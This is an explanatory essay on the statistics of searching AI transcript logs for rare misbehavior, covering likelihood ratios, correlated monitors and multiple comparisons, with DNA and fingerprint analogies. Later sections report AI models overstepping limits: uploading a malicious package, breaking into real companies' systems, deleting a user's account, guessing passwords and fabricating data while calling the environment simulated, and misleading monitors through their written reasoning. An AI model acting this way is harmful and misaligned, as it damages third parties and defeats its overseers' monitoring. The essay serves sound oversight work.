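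Jane Bolding, a nurse in Maryland, stood trial in 1988 for murdering patients. She had been the primary nurse on duty for 57 cardiac arrests, while no other nurse had had more than five in a comparable period. An epidemiologist testified that the chance of a coincidence was about one in 100 trillion. The judge acquitted her because the figures showed that she was present but did not connect her with a criminal act. Green and colleagues point out that a California couple once won two lotteries in a day, which someone estimated had a one in 26 trillion chance of happening, and nobody concluded that the lotteries were rigged. Murder by medical staff is also very rare, with perhaps a dozen documented cases a year among many millions of workers, so a court has to weigh one improbable explanation against another.

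A flagged transcript raises the same two questions. A developer may want to know whether this transcript actually shows the misbehavior, or whether the model ever behaves this way. The number of transcripts searched affects the two answers differently.

### Is this transcript a case?

Before the search, the odds that a given transcript is a case are b to 1 − b, where b is the base rate. If r and f are the recall and false positive rate of the whole pipeline, a hit has a likelihood ratio of r/f. Multiplying the two gives:

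posterior odds = br/((1 − b)f)

In the earlier search of 10 million transcripts, b is one in a million, r is 72% and f is 0.05%, so the odds are again 1 to 694.

The number of transcripts, n, does not appear in this formula. Searching twice as many transcripts should produce twice as many true hits and twice as many false ones, so the share of hits that are true stays the same. A developer who knows b, r and f can ignore the size of the search. In practice b is usually uncertain, and a larger log helps estimate it.

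Other hits also matter less than they do in DNA work. If two people in a database match a stain left by one person, at most one of them is the source. Slooten and Meester therefore divide each person's weight by the total for everyone, including people outside the database, so a strong rival lowers a suspect's probability. But two flagged transcripts can both be cases, so if the developer knows the three rates and the transcripts are independent, finding another hit does not change the odds for the first.

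A detector's precision depends heavily on the base rate. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a precision of 97% to 99% for a detector of failed agent runs, but 144 of the 165 runs in its test were failures. If 1% of runs failed, precision would be about 7%.

### Does the model ever do this?

A developer might suspect that a model sabotages its work in one transcript in 10 million, and want to compare this with the claim that it never does. If the suspicion is right, a log of 10 million transcripts will contain an average of one case, of which a pipeline with 72% recall will find 0.72. The pipeline in the running example would hide that among 5,000 false hits, so this calculation uses a much stricter one with the same recall but only one false hit on average.

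The number of rare, independent events in a large collection follows a Poisson distribution. If the average number is λ, the chance of exactly k events is:

λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

Under a Poisson distribution, the chance of exactly one hit is λe^(−λ), where λ is the average number of hits. If the model never sabotages its work, the average is 1 and the chance of exactly one hit is 36.8%. If the suspicion is right, the average is 1.72 and the chance is 30.8%. Dividing 30.8% by 36.8% gives a likelihood ratio of 0.84, so finding exactly one hit is slight evidence against the suspicion.

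Finding only one hit slightly weakens the case for sabotage, even though that hit might be a real case, because the developer expected one hit from false alarms alone. A model that sabotaged its work at the suspected rate would produce two or more hits 51% of the time, compared with 26% for an innocent model.

If the pipeline instead produces only 0.01 false hits on average, an innocent model has a 1% chance of producing exactly one hit, and a model with the suspected rate has a 35% chance. The likelihood ratio is then about 35.5.

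If s is the expected number of true hits and m is the expected number of false ones, the likelihood ratio for a single hit is:

e^(−s) × (1 + s/m)

As the suspected rate of misbehavior rises, the second factor grows because the model is more likely to produce a hit, but the first factor shrinks because the model should have produced more than one.

| Suspected rate | True hits expected (s) | Likelihood ratio if m = 1 | Likelihood ratio if m = 0.01 |
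|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 0.072 | 1.00 | 7.6 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.72 | 0.84 | 35.5 |
| 1 in 1 million | 7.2 | 0.006 | 0.54 |

At a suspected rate of one in a million, the search should find about seven cases. A single hit is therefore evidence against that rate, even when false alarms are very rare. It is still good evidence for a lower rate, such as one in 10 million. If a search produces no more hits than the developer expected from false alarms, the count does not support any suspected rate above zero.

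The size of the search affects how strongly a single hit supports the suspected rate of sabotage. Suppose the developer runs the pipeline that averages one false hit per 10 million transcripts on only 100,000 transcripts, and gets one hit. The expected numbers of false and true hits both fall a hundredfold, to 0.01 and 0.0072. The likelihood ratio for the suspected rate is about 1.7, compared with 0.84 for one hit in the full log. But if the model does sabotage one transcript in 10 million, the odds that the flagged transcript is a case of sabotage are 0.72 to 1 in both searches.

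*DNA database matches* explains that the choice between 1/p and 1/(np) depends partly on the question asked, which is why forensic statisticians could defend both.

A developer can also combine the two calculations. Suppose the chance before the search was 50% that the model sabotages one transcript in 10 million, and 50% that it never does. After one hit in the full log:

| False hits expected | Chance that the model does this | Chance that this transcript is a case |
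|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 19% |
| 0.01 | 97% | 96% |

When one false hit is expected, the developer should still take seriously the suspicion that the model misbehaves, but should treat this particular transcript as probably a false alarm. If reviewers confirm that the transcript shows the misbehavior, they no longer need the calculation to show that the model misbehaves at least sometimes.

These results depend heavily on the expected number of false hits, which developers rarely know well. Suppose a developer thinks that 0.01 and 1 are equally plausible. The likelihood ratio for one hit would be 35.5 if the number were 0.01 and 0.84 if it were 1, but under this uncertainty it is about 1.7. It is far below the midpoint because the hit itself suggests that the pipeline is the less accurate one, since an innocent log would rarely produce a hit if the expected number were 0.01. A developer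 who wants to learn much from a single hit must therefore measure f very precisely beforehand.

SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months, and that about 1,000 conversations raised moderate-severity alerts. Many of those alerts came from employees deliberately testing the system. To judge whether the rest point to a problem with the models, an outsider would need to know how many alerts a well-behaved model would have caused.

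### The highest score in a large log

So far we have treated a monitor's result as a yes or no. Many monitors instead give each transcript a score, and reviewers start with the highest. In a large log, the highest score will be extreme even if no transcript contains misbehavior.

Suppose innocent transcripts have normally distributed scores, which form a bell curve. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the average highest score among n of them, in standard deviations above the mean:

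(0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)^4

This gives a highest score of about 3.9 for a log of 10,000 transcripts and 5.3 for a log of 10 million. The highest score varies little among logs of the same size, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 for the smaller size and 0.23 for the larger.

A score of 5 would therefore be remarkable in the smaller log, where the chance that at least one innocent transcript exceeds it is about 1 in 350. In a log of 10 million, about three innocent transcripts should exceed it. Having the highest score in a log is not in itself evidence of misbehavior, because every log has a highest-scoring transcript.

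The score can still be strong evidence. Its likelihood ratio depends on how often cases and innocent transcripts receive that score, and the size of the log doesn't change it. But the ratio is hard to measure. If the developer calibrates the monitor on 10,000 innocent transcripts, the highest score will probably be around 3.9, so the developer has no direct data on scores above 5 and has to assume that the bell curve continues. Real logs contain bizarre but innocent transcripts, and if ten times as many of these score around 5 as the curve predicts, the true likelihood ratio is a tenth of the developer's estimate.

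A transcript with no misbehavior can also outrank one with misbehavior. Slooten and Meester tested this problem for DNA by simulating siblings of unknown offenders and adding them to a database of about 100,000 Dutch profiles. They ranked everyone by how strongly the DNA suggested a sibling of the offender. The true sibling came first in only 31% of searches, in the top ten in about 52%, and in the top 200 in 79%.

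The results also varied with the offender's profile. The sibling had a 67% chance of ranking in the top five for one rare profile, but a 64% chance of ranking in the top 300 for a more common one. Similarly, a monitor may rank blatant sabotage near the top of a log but rank sabotage that resembles routine work below thousands of innocent transcripts.

### The Brandon Mayfield case

On March 11, 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid, killing about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and asked for help identifying it. The FBI ran the print through a computer system that returned 20 candidates, and an examiner compared their prints with the one from the bag. On March 19 the FBI identified one of the 20, an Oregon lawyer named Brandon Mayfield, as the source. A second examiner and a unit chief agreed.

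The FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance. Agents learned that he was Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute, but found nothing that specifically linked him to the bombings. In April the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative. The FBI sent an examiner to Madrid to defend the match, and on May 6 arrested Mayfield as a material witness, according to the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General.

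On May 19 an independent expert appointed by the court agreed that the print was Mayfield's. The same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to an Algerian named Ouhnane Daoud. The court released Mayfield the next day and dismissed the case on May 24, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006).

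Ten of the details that examiners used to identify Mayfield also helped other examiners to identify Daoud, although the two men's fingerprints were not identical. The court's expert later said he had never seen or read of prints from two different people that shared even eight such details. His experience was a poor guide here because the computer had searched the prints of more than 47 million people for the closest ones. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* warns that such a search finds the prints "most likely to confuse an examiner".

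A member of a professional certification board told the Inspector General that he had encountered 25 to 30 wrong identifications in 14 years, and that all but one involved candidates from computer searches. This suggests that near matches are a real danger, though the evidence would be weaker if most comparisons in those years began with a computer search.

The search helped cause the error, but more careful work could have prevented it. The examiners charted five features in the crime-scene print that had no counterpart in Daoud's. The Inspector General found little or no support for these features in the blurred print itself, and concluded that the examiners had reasoned backward from Mayfield's print. The near match had led them to see further similarities that were not there.

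Mayfield's case involved a fingerprint, and a fingerprint examiner's error rate depends on how similar the two prints are. Suppose an examiner wrongly matches one in 10,000 pairs of prints from different people when the pairs are random, but one in 100 when a computer has picked the closest print from millions. The likelihood ratio for a match after a computer search is then at most 100, not 10,000. With a clean DNA profile, an innocent person either matches or does not, and p is the chance of a match. Mayfield's case therefore does not show that experts should multiply p by the size of the database.

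A developer should likewise measure the error rates of later filters and human reviewers on innocent transcripts that scored highly, not on random ones. *Quantification of the weight of fingerprint evidence* (2018) takes this approach when testing a method for weighing fingerprint evidence, using the most similar print from a different person as well as random prints. It treats the similar print as the worst case and compares it to finding a suspect through a database.

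### False alarms from the same environment

The Poisson calculation assumes that hits are independent. But false alarms can cluster, as DNA matches can among relatives, because thousands of transcripts may share one environment (a set of tasks and software) and its faults.

Anthropic found such a cluster in the training of Claude Mythos 5. In about 0.025% of training episodes, the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and justified it by saying that the environment was simulated. These episodes were concentrated in a subset of tasks that involved using websites and computer applications. In some of the tasks, a flaw made the intended solution unavailable, so the model tried guessing passwords or making up data. The behavior was undesirable, but the websites really were simulated, so in a search for harm to real systems, every flag on these episodes would be a false alarm.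 At that rate, 10 million training episodes would include 2,500 such episodes.

Clusters like this can make a log with no misbehavior appear to contain strong evidence of it. Suppose a search of such a log produces one false hit on average, but false hits always arrive in groups of ten because they come from faulty environments. Almost 10% of searches will then produce ten or more false hits. A developer who treats the hits as independent will instead calculate that this happens in only about one in 9 million searches.

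The developer can partly solve this by grouping related hits by environment and comparing the number of groups, rather than transcripts, with the number expected from false alarms. This requires judgment about which transcripts belong together, and a developer who chooses the grouping rules after reading the hits could make the count support either conclusion.

Real misbehavior also comes in clusters, so many hits in one environment are not necessarily false. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, involving six runs, from a review of 141,006 test runs. In four of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, which had the same name as the exercise's fictional target. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, involving a seventh run, in transcripts that the review had missed. All seven runs came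 from tests that one outside partner had built and that had internet access by mistake.

The seven harmful runs are therefore not seven independent pieces of evidence about how often Claude attacks real systems. The four attacks on one company show mainly that Opus 4.7 repeated the behavior when it met the same conditions. They are much weaker evidence about how often other conditions would lead to an attack.

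A confirmed case should also change how reviewers treat other hits from the same environment. Suppose they learn that a particular fault leads the model to misbehave in one run out of ten. The prior odds of misbehavior in another run with that fault are then 1 to 9 instead of 1 to a million. With the earlier pipeline's likelihood ratio of 1,440, the odds that a hit in such a run is real are 160 to 1. But an unusual environment may also cause more false alarms. If the false positive rate there is ten times higher, the odds fall to 16 to 1.

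### Monitors that share errors

Developers often ask a second monitor to check the first. The value of its agreement depends on whether the two make the same mistakes.

Suppose each monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. If they err independently, both will flag 81% of cases and 0.01% of innocent transcripts, for a likelihood ratio of 8,100. If their errors have a correlation of ρ (zero means no correlation and one means that they always err together), the share of innocent transcripts that both flag is:

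f² + ρf(1 − f)

If the two monitors' false alarms have a correlation of 0.56, both flag 0.56% of innocent transcripts, instead of the 0.01% expected if they were independent. In a log of 10 million innocent transcripts, that is about 56,000 shared false alarms instead of 1,000. Even if their misses are equally correlated, so that both flag 86% of real cases, the likelihood ratio is only about 150. One monitor alone had a ratio of 90, so the second adds very little.

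The figure of 0.56 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which had AI models choose the better of two responses. The errors of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had this correlation, even though different companies make the three models. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been with independent errors. Spotting sabotage is a different task, so the correlation between two monitors could be higher or lower.

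Hossain and colleagues also estimate how many independent judges a group is worth, using the formula:

k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Five smaller models, each prompted in two ways, served as ten judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. The three frontier models were worth about 1.4. This number measures how much information the votes contain, not how accurate the judges are. The three frontier models still reached 93% accuracy by majority vote, higher than a mixed group of 11 models worth 3.8 independent judges.

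It is unclear how much a developer gains by using a monitor from another company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer, models with the same base architecture, and accurate models. In the newer experiment, frontier models from different companies were about as correlated as those from a single company. As models improve, they may share more of their remaining mistakes. Frontier and smaller models shared few errors with each other, so a less accurate monitor could still provide a useful second opinion.

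Using a different type of monitor may not prevent shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, a cheaper and faster kind of automated grader. Developers also can't rely on disagreements to expose shared errors, because *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that two monitors that consistently make the same error never disagree about it.

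Changing what the monitor reads may help more. The Anthropic monitor that missed Mythos 5's malicious upload flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. After researchers removed the written reasoning that had misled it, it flagged about 50%. In another incident, the monitor caught an internal research model only because that model had identified the harm in its written reasoning. When the monitor saw the actions without the reasoning, it flagged nothing. Running both versions would have caught both incidents, but the version without the reasoning would also have added false alarms.

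## Searching for many behaviors at once

Each search so far has looked for one kind of misbehavior. Developers usually look for many kinds in several model versions, then report what stands out. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of how Anthropic tested an earlier model, lists about 30 scores for traits such as safety and honesty, based on 2,300 simulated sessions per model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports, for example, that Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5 but was less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it had finished a task.

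An audit that compares a model with three older ones on 30 scores makes 90 comparisons. Even if all the models behaved identically, four or five differences should pass the usual 5% significance test. With 2,300 sessions per model, real differences may be much too large to attribute to chance. But someone who sees only the differences that stood out cannot tell how many to expect by chance.

### Two hundred comparisons

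Suppose a developer checks 10 new versions of a model for 20 behaviors, comparing each version with the same older model. That makes 200 comparisons. For each one, the developer calculates a p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two models really behave the same. (This is a different quantity from the random match probability, p.)

If no version differs from the older model, 200 comparisons at a threshold of 0.05 will still produce 10 findings on average. The developer might report only the most striking one, such as version 7 hiding its errors more often, with a p-value of 0.003. That is weaker evidence than it appears, because 200 comparisons would produce an average of 0.6 p-values that small by chance.

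Statisticians limit such mistakes mainly by controlling one of two error rates. The family-wise error rate is the chance that a set of comparisons produces at least one false finding. The false discovery rate is the average share of findings that are false, counting the share as zero when a search has no findings.

The Bonferroni correction controls the family-wise error rate by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons. With 200 comparisons, the threshold drops from 0.05 to 0.00025. Each comparison then has at most a 0.025% chance of producing a false finding, so the chance that any of the 200 does is at most 5%.

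Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) proposed a less strict method in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*. The developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. Each p-value's threshold is its rank times the chosen false discovery rate, divided by the number of comparisons. At a rate of 10%, the thresholds are 0.0005, 0.0010, 0.0015 and so on. The developer finds the largest p-value that is no higher than its threshold, and keeps it and all the smaller ones.

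| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold (5%) | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold (10%) | Kept by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.00025 | 0.0005 | Both |
| 2 | 0.0006 | 0.00025 | 0.0010 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| 3 | 0.0013 | 0.00025 | 0.0015 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| 4 | 0.0030 | 0.00025 | 0.0020 | Neither |

If the other 196 p-values are all above their thresholds, Bonferroni keeps one finding and Benjamini-Hochberg keeps three.

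The second method compares the number of low p-values found with the number expected by chance. By chance alone, 200 comparisons should produce, on average, at most 0.26 p-values of 0.0013 or less. The developer has three, so roughly 9% of them should be false. Adding the fourth would raise the expected number of false findings to 0.6 out of four, or 15%, which is over the limit.

The gap between one finding and three comes partly from choosing a rate of 10% rather than 5%. At 5%, Benjamini-Hochberg would also keep only one finding. A developer should therefore choose the rate before seeing the p-values.

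### Which method to use

Bonferroni suits decisions that a single false finding would spoil, such as publicly accusing a model of sabotage. In screening, reviewers check each finding further and a false lead wastes only some of their time, so Benjamini-Hochberg is a better fit. Benjamini and Hochberg give the example of screening chemicals as possible drugs, where researchers want as many candidates as possible but too many false leads would burden the next phase of testing.

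They also reanalyzed a trial that compared two treatments in 421 heart attack patients. The original analysis found fewer deaths with one treatment, with a p-value of 0.0095, but deaths were one of a group of 15 outcomes, and the analysis didn't correct for multiple comparisons. Bonferroni, with a threshold of 0.0033, keeps three findings about allergic reactions and bleeding and drops the one about deaths. Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% keeps all four, because its threshold for the fourth-smallest p-value is 0.013.

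A false discovery rate of 10% is the average share of findings that are false, taken over many searches, including those that find nothing. It does not give each finding a 90% chance of being real, and the weakest finding on a list is less certain than the strongest. If a developer runs 100 searches in which no model differs, about 10 will still produce findings, all of them false.

Benjamini and Hochberg proved their guarantee for independent comparisons, but these 200 are not independent because they all use the same older model. If that model happened to look unusually honest in its sample, all 10 new versions would look worse. Bonferroni's guarantee holds even when comparisons are correlated. Benjamini-Yekutieli, a stricter variant of the Benjamini-Hochberg method, also allows for any kind of correlation, but with 200 comparisons it divides every threshold by about 5.9, and none of the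 four findings would meet its threshold. Developers often don't need this much caution, since the original method also works for some common kinds of positive correlation.

Both methods depend on which comparisons the developer counts. Correcting separately for the 20 behaviors in each version gives a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025, and the three smallest p-values fall below it. But each version has up to a 5% chance of a false finding, and across 10 independent versions the chance of at least one can reach 40%. If the developer instead compares every version with every other, the formula in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives 10 × 9 / 2, or 45 pairs. With 20 behaviors, that makes 900 comparisons and lowers the threshold to 0.000056, so a p-value of 0.0001 would not pass.

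No formula determines which count is right, but a developer can at least report which one they used. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), on bias in language models, corrects for the many words tested within each comparison, but not for testing across models, measures and nine subject areas. It therefore treats patterns across subject areas as descriptions rather than confirmed findings.

### The look-elsewhere effect

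Particle physicists have the same problem when they search a graph for a bump that would indicate a new particle of unknown mass. They call it the look-elsewhere effect. A local p-value is the chance that random variation alone would produce a bump at least as strong as the one observed at one particular mass, and a global p-value is the chance that it would produce one anywhere in the range of masses searched.

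Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, give the Higgs boson as an example. ATLAS, one of the experiments that discovered it, reported a local p-value of 1.7 in a billion and a global p-value about 100 times larger, which was still strong evidence.

Physicists usually require a result of five standard deviations before they claim a discovery. Chance alone would produce a result that large about 1 time in 3.5 million. The convention goes back to a 1968 survey by the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld, who estimated that his field produced at least 100,000 potential bumps in its data a year. At that rate, chance would produce several four-standard-deviation bumps every year, but a five-standard-deviation bump only about every 35 years.

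Physicists also disagree about what to count as "elsewhere." A graduate student may count the masses in one analysis, while the head of a laboratory could count every analysis by every team. Grosso and colleagues recommend stating which definition a global p-value uses.

To calculate a global p-value, physicists can run the whole search many times on simulated data that contain no new particle. An AI developer can instead shuffle the labels that show which version produced each transcript, only swapping labels within the same task, and repeat all 200 comparisons after each shuffle. If 12 of 1,000 shuffles produce a p-value of 0.0001 or less in at least one comparison, the global p-value is about 0.012. This method accounts for correlations between the comparisons because the shuffled data contain them too.

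### Giving implausible behaviors low priors

The developer can also use Bayes' rule with no separate correction, as Balding and Donnelly did when they rejected the multiple-testing analogy for DNA. The developer then gives each behavior its own prior odds, lower for less plausible ones.

Suppose the data give a likelihood ratio of 500 for each of two behaviors. The first is that a new version more often claims to have run tests that it skipped. Earlier versions did this too, so the developer gives it prior odds of 1 to 10. The second is that the new version sabotages code only when the project concerns Norway, and the developer gives this prior odds of 1 to 10,000. The posterior odds are 50 to 1 for the first behavior and 1 to 20 for the second. The other 198 comparisons do not enter the calculation.

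Low priors provide much of the protection that a correction for multiple comparisons would. A developer who expects about one real difference in 200 comparisons should start with average odds of 1 to 199, so a finding needs a likelihood ratio of about 200 to reach even odds. Physicists make a similar judgment when they accept weaker evidence for a process that established theory predicts than for one it doesn't, a distinction that Grosso and colleagues call ultimately Bayesian.

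In *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) argue that the multiple comparisons problem can "disappear entirely" if researchers estimate all the differences together. Their multilevel models use partial pooling, which moves each estimate toward the overall average. Suppose a behavior appears in 2% of sessions on average, but in 6% of one version's sessions. If true rates typically vary by one percentage point between versions and small samples add two points of random variation, the model will give that version's own data a fifth of the weight and estimate its rate at 2.8%.

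The Bayesian approach works badly when developers invent the priors after the search. Suppose nobody had thought of Norway until it appeared in the results. A developer can then easily come up with an explanation, such as some odd Norwegian documents in the training data, and decide that the prior odds should have been 1 to 10. The posterior odds, which had been 1 to 20, become 50 to 1 without any new evidence.

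Developers can avoid this by writing down the priors before the search and checking that their total is plausible. For example, giving each of 200 possible differences a 10% chance means expecting about 20 of them to be real. If an unlisted behavior turns up, its prior should reflect how many equally strange patterns someone could have noticed.

### Rewriting the prompt after reading the logs

Comparisons are harder to count when a developer keeps rewriting a monitor's prompt. Suppose a monitor finds no difference in how often two versions of a model deceive users. The developer reads some transcripts, decides the prompt was too narrow, rewrites it, and runs the monitor again on the same logs. After several drafts of the prompt, the newer model looks worse, and the developer reports only the last draft and its p-value.

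If the two versions behave the same and the developer tries 20 independent prompts, there is a 64% chance that at least one will give a p-value below 0.05. Drafts of the same prompt overlap, which lowers this figure. But a developer who bases each draft on the transcripts that seemed to show a difference last time can raise it again.

Tuning can also make a monitor's false positive rate look too low. Suppose a prompt raises 50 false alarms and the developer adds exceptions until none remain. Those exceptions fit the 50 transcripts the developer read, but new logs will contain innocent behavior that is unusual in other ways. If the developer assumes the false positive rate is near zero, the next hit will look like much stronger evidence than it is.

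*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how large such an effect can be. The researchers generated records that each contained 10,000 random numbers and a random label, so nothing could predict the label correctly more than half the time. They split the records into a training set and a held-out set, picked numbers that correlated with the label in both, and combined 500 of them into a predictor. It appeared to be right more than 63% of the time, even on the held-out set. The held-out set was no longer a fair test because they had already used it to choose the numbers.

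AI researchers sometimes reuse test sets in a milder way. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, built a monitor to detect when agents refused a task. It scored 0.998 out of 1 on a set of labeled transcripts. When they reviewed the results, they noticed that some models gave up and claimed the task was impossible. They added this behavior to the definition of an indirect refusal and reran the monitor on the same set.

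Reading the transcripts revealed a real gap in the definition. The score was already nearly perfect, so one small change probably did little to inflate it. But the second run could not show how well the new definition would work on other logs, and Dubois and colleagues themselves warn against fitting a monitor too closely to specific cases.

Meridian Labs' *Validation*, part of the documentation for the software they used, suggests building a test set by reading transcripts and picking good examples, and calls such a set a "rough heuristic" for judging changes to a prompt. This is a reasonable way to develop a monitor, but hand-picked examples cannot show how often the monitor will be wrong on ordinary traffic.

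### Keeping some logs unread

The simplest remedy is to divide the logs before anyone reads them. The developer can explore one part, rewriting prompts as often as necessary, and then run the final prompts once on the held-out logs. Grosso and colleagues recommend a similar approach in physics: using a broad scan for anomalies only as a screening tool, then running a targeted search on independent data.

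Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea at Google DeepMind in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*. They had AI models look for patterns in other models' behavior, such as writing longer recipes in French than in English, or drawing too many cats of one color. When the searching models relied on their own judgment, between 40% and nearly all of the patterns they reported were false, depending on the method.

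The researchers then reserved half of each search's queries for testing the proposed patterns on fresh outputs, and applied a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure that allows for any correlation between behaviors. This lowered the false discovery rate to about 10%, their target. But with the same total number of queries, the searches found 36% fewer real patterns on average. The researchers recovered some of this loss with a method that adjusts to the number of patterns a search actually tests.

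Holding out logs has a bigger drawback when the behavior is very rare, because the developer may have to write the prompt without a real example. If a log contains 10 true cases and the developer explores a random tenth of it, there is a 35% chance that the explored part contains none. The split should keep all the runs of one task together. Otherwise, a prompt tuned to a quirk of that task will seem to work on the held-out logs too.

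Before opening the held-out logs, the developer should settle the monitor's model and prompt, the threshold, the definition of a true case, and the list of comparisons. If the developer rewrites the monitor again because of the result, those logs count as exploratory data and the next test needs new ones. Dwork and colleagues designed a way to reuse held-out data safely by giving the analyst only limited, slightly noisy answers. However, their experiments allowed errors of up to four percentage points, which is far too large for behavior that occurs in one transcript in a million.

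New traffic can serve as held-out data because nobody has read it yet. But repeating the 200 comparisons every month makes 2,400 a year, and the developer should count them all.

The developer should also record every query, including those that found nothing. Software can do this automatically. Without such a record, an outsider can't tell whether a p-value of 0.0001 came from one comparison or from 30 prompts with 200 comparisons each. In the second case there are 6,000 comparisons, so chance alone should produce 0.6 p-values that small on average.

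These precautions protect against chance findings but not against a monitor that consistently makes the same mistake. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026), which corrects its results for 16 comparisons, notes that such corrections don't change what a test measures. If a monitor flags a new version's terse style as evasiveness, it will do the same in the held-out logs, and the false finding may have a very small p-value.

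## Checking a hit with new evidence

To check a hit, the developer needs evidence that wasn't used to select it, like the new loci in a DNA case. Every hit looks suspicious in the text the monitor read, but a server's record of deleted files could still either support or weaken the suspicion.

### When two likelihood ratios multiply

A hit from the search of 10 million transcripts has odds of 1 to 694 of being a true case. These become the prior odds for the next piece of evidence. Suppose the behavior is secretly deleting files, and the server's records contain an unrequested deletion for 90% of true cases and 0.1% of innocent transcripts. Finding such a deletion has a likelihood ratio of 900, which raises the odds to about 1.3 to 1.

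As with the two stages of that search, multiplying is valid only if the monitor and the server check err independently, both among true cases and among innocent transcripts. Their results will still be correlated across the whole log, because misbehavior causes both, but this correlation doesn't make multiplying invalid.

The new evidence is weaker when something innocent can cause both it and the flag. For example, automatic cleanup jobs might draw flags and also delete files that nobody asked about. If 5% of the flagged innocent transcripts show such a deletion, the ratio is only 18 and the odds are 1 to 39.

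Forensic laboratories get new evidence by typing more loci. The European Union's Prüm system, which lets police in one member state search another's DNA database, has accepted matches at as few as six loci. On Brenner's average figures, two unrelated people match at six loci about once in 6.5 million comparisons. If one country sends 10,000 unsolved crime-scene profiles to be compared with a million people, it should expect about 1,500 coincidental matches. If the database also holds the true source of 500 of the samples, three in four matches are false. Typing four more loci would leave an average of 0.04 false matches and keep all the true ones.

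The new loci work so well because an unrelated person who matches at the first six is no more likely than anyone else to match at the next four. But brothers inherit the same pair of values at a quarter of their loci on average, and can also match by chance at others. A brother of the source therefore has a chance of at least 1 in 1,024 of matching at five new loci, compared with about 1 in 476,000 for an unrelated person. Testing more loci also can't reveal that someone switched two samples. That requires a fresh sample from the suspect, so the FBI's second test of Raymond Jenkins, which used one, was worth more than the extra loci alone.

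Unlike the 1992 committee's rule, Bayes' rule keeps the original evidence as well as the new.

### Three claims about one hit

Even if a match is certain, it settles only one question. In the 1990s, British forensic scientists set out a hierarchy of propositions to separate the claims that a piece of evidence might support. People who search AI logs need to separate claims in a similar way.

| Level | In a burglary | In an AI log |
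|---|---|---|
| Source | The blood on the window came from the suspect | The log shows the act |
| Activity | The suspect broke the window | The model did it in the real world |
| Offense | The suspect committed burglary | The model deceived someone or knew what it was doing |

Evidence that strongly supports one claim can be nearly worthless for the next. If the suspect used to live in the house, a DNA likelihood ratio of a billion shows that the blood is his but is little evidence that he broke the window. Similarly, a log may show beyond doubt that a model uploaded malicious code, but not whether the code reached a real server or a simulated one. Network records and the server's owner can settle that question, but not what the model knew.

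### The incidents in Anthropic's tests

The cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 show how far apart the levels can be. Each took place in a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a secret. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but it did because of a misconfiguration.

Claude Mythos 5 found a document instructing a fictional company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist. It set out to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI. It needed an email address to do this and a phone number to get the email address, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. It then found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. PyPI removed the package within the hour, but fifteen real systems had already installed it. One was a security company's scanner, which leaked credentials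 that Mythos 5 used to enter the security company's database.

Claude Opus 4.7 failed to break into its fictional target, found a real company with nearly the same name, and downloaded its users' data. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it also deleted a user's account. An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down on a 24-hour timer. It scanned about 9,000 other machines, broke into a real company's system, and stopped when it recognized the company was real. In the fourth incident, which Anthropic found later and has studied less, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its target. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command did not work, and it then broke into a stranger's machine.

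The first two claims were soon settled. The transcripts recorded the acts, and the acts had reached real systems. Outside complaints would not have revealed this, because the two organizations that Anthropic had managed to contact by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions.

On the third claim, Anthropic was lenient in its July report. It described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment (a harness is the software that runs a test). It argued that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. But it criticized how far Mythos 5 had gone and warned against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

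Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reached a harsher conclusion. It found that the models interpreted evidence selectively to justify what they were doing (biased reasoning) and tended to press on with a task even when this could cause harm (recklessness).

### Why the reading changed

The July report relied largely on the models' written reasoning, in which they regularly called the internet a simulation. Anthropic now thinks it should not have used Claude's statements to make such strong claims about its beliefs. In September, it compared those statements with other evidence.

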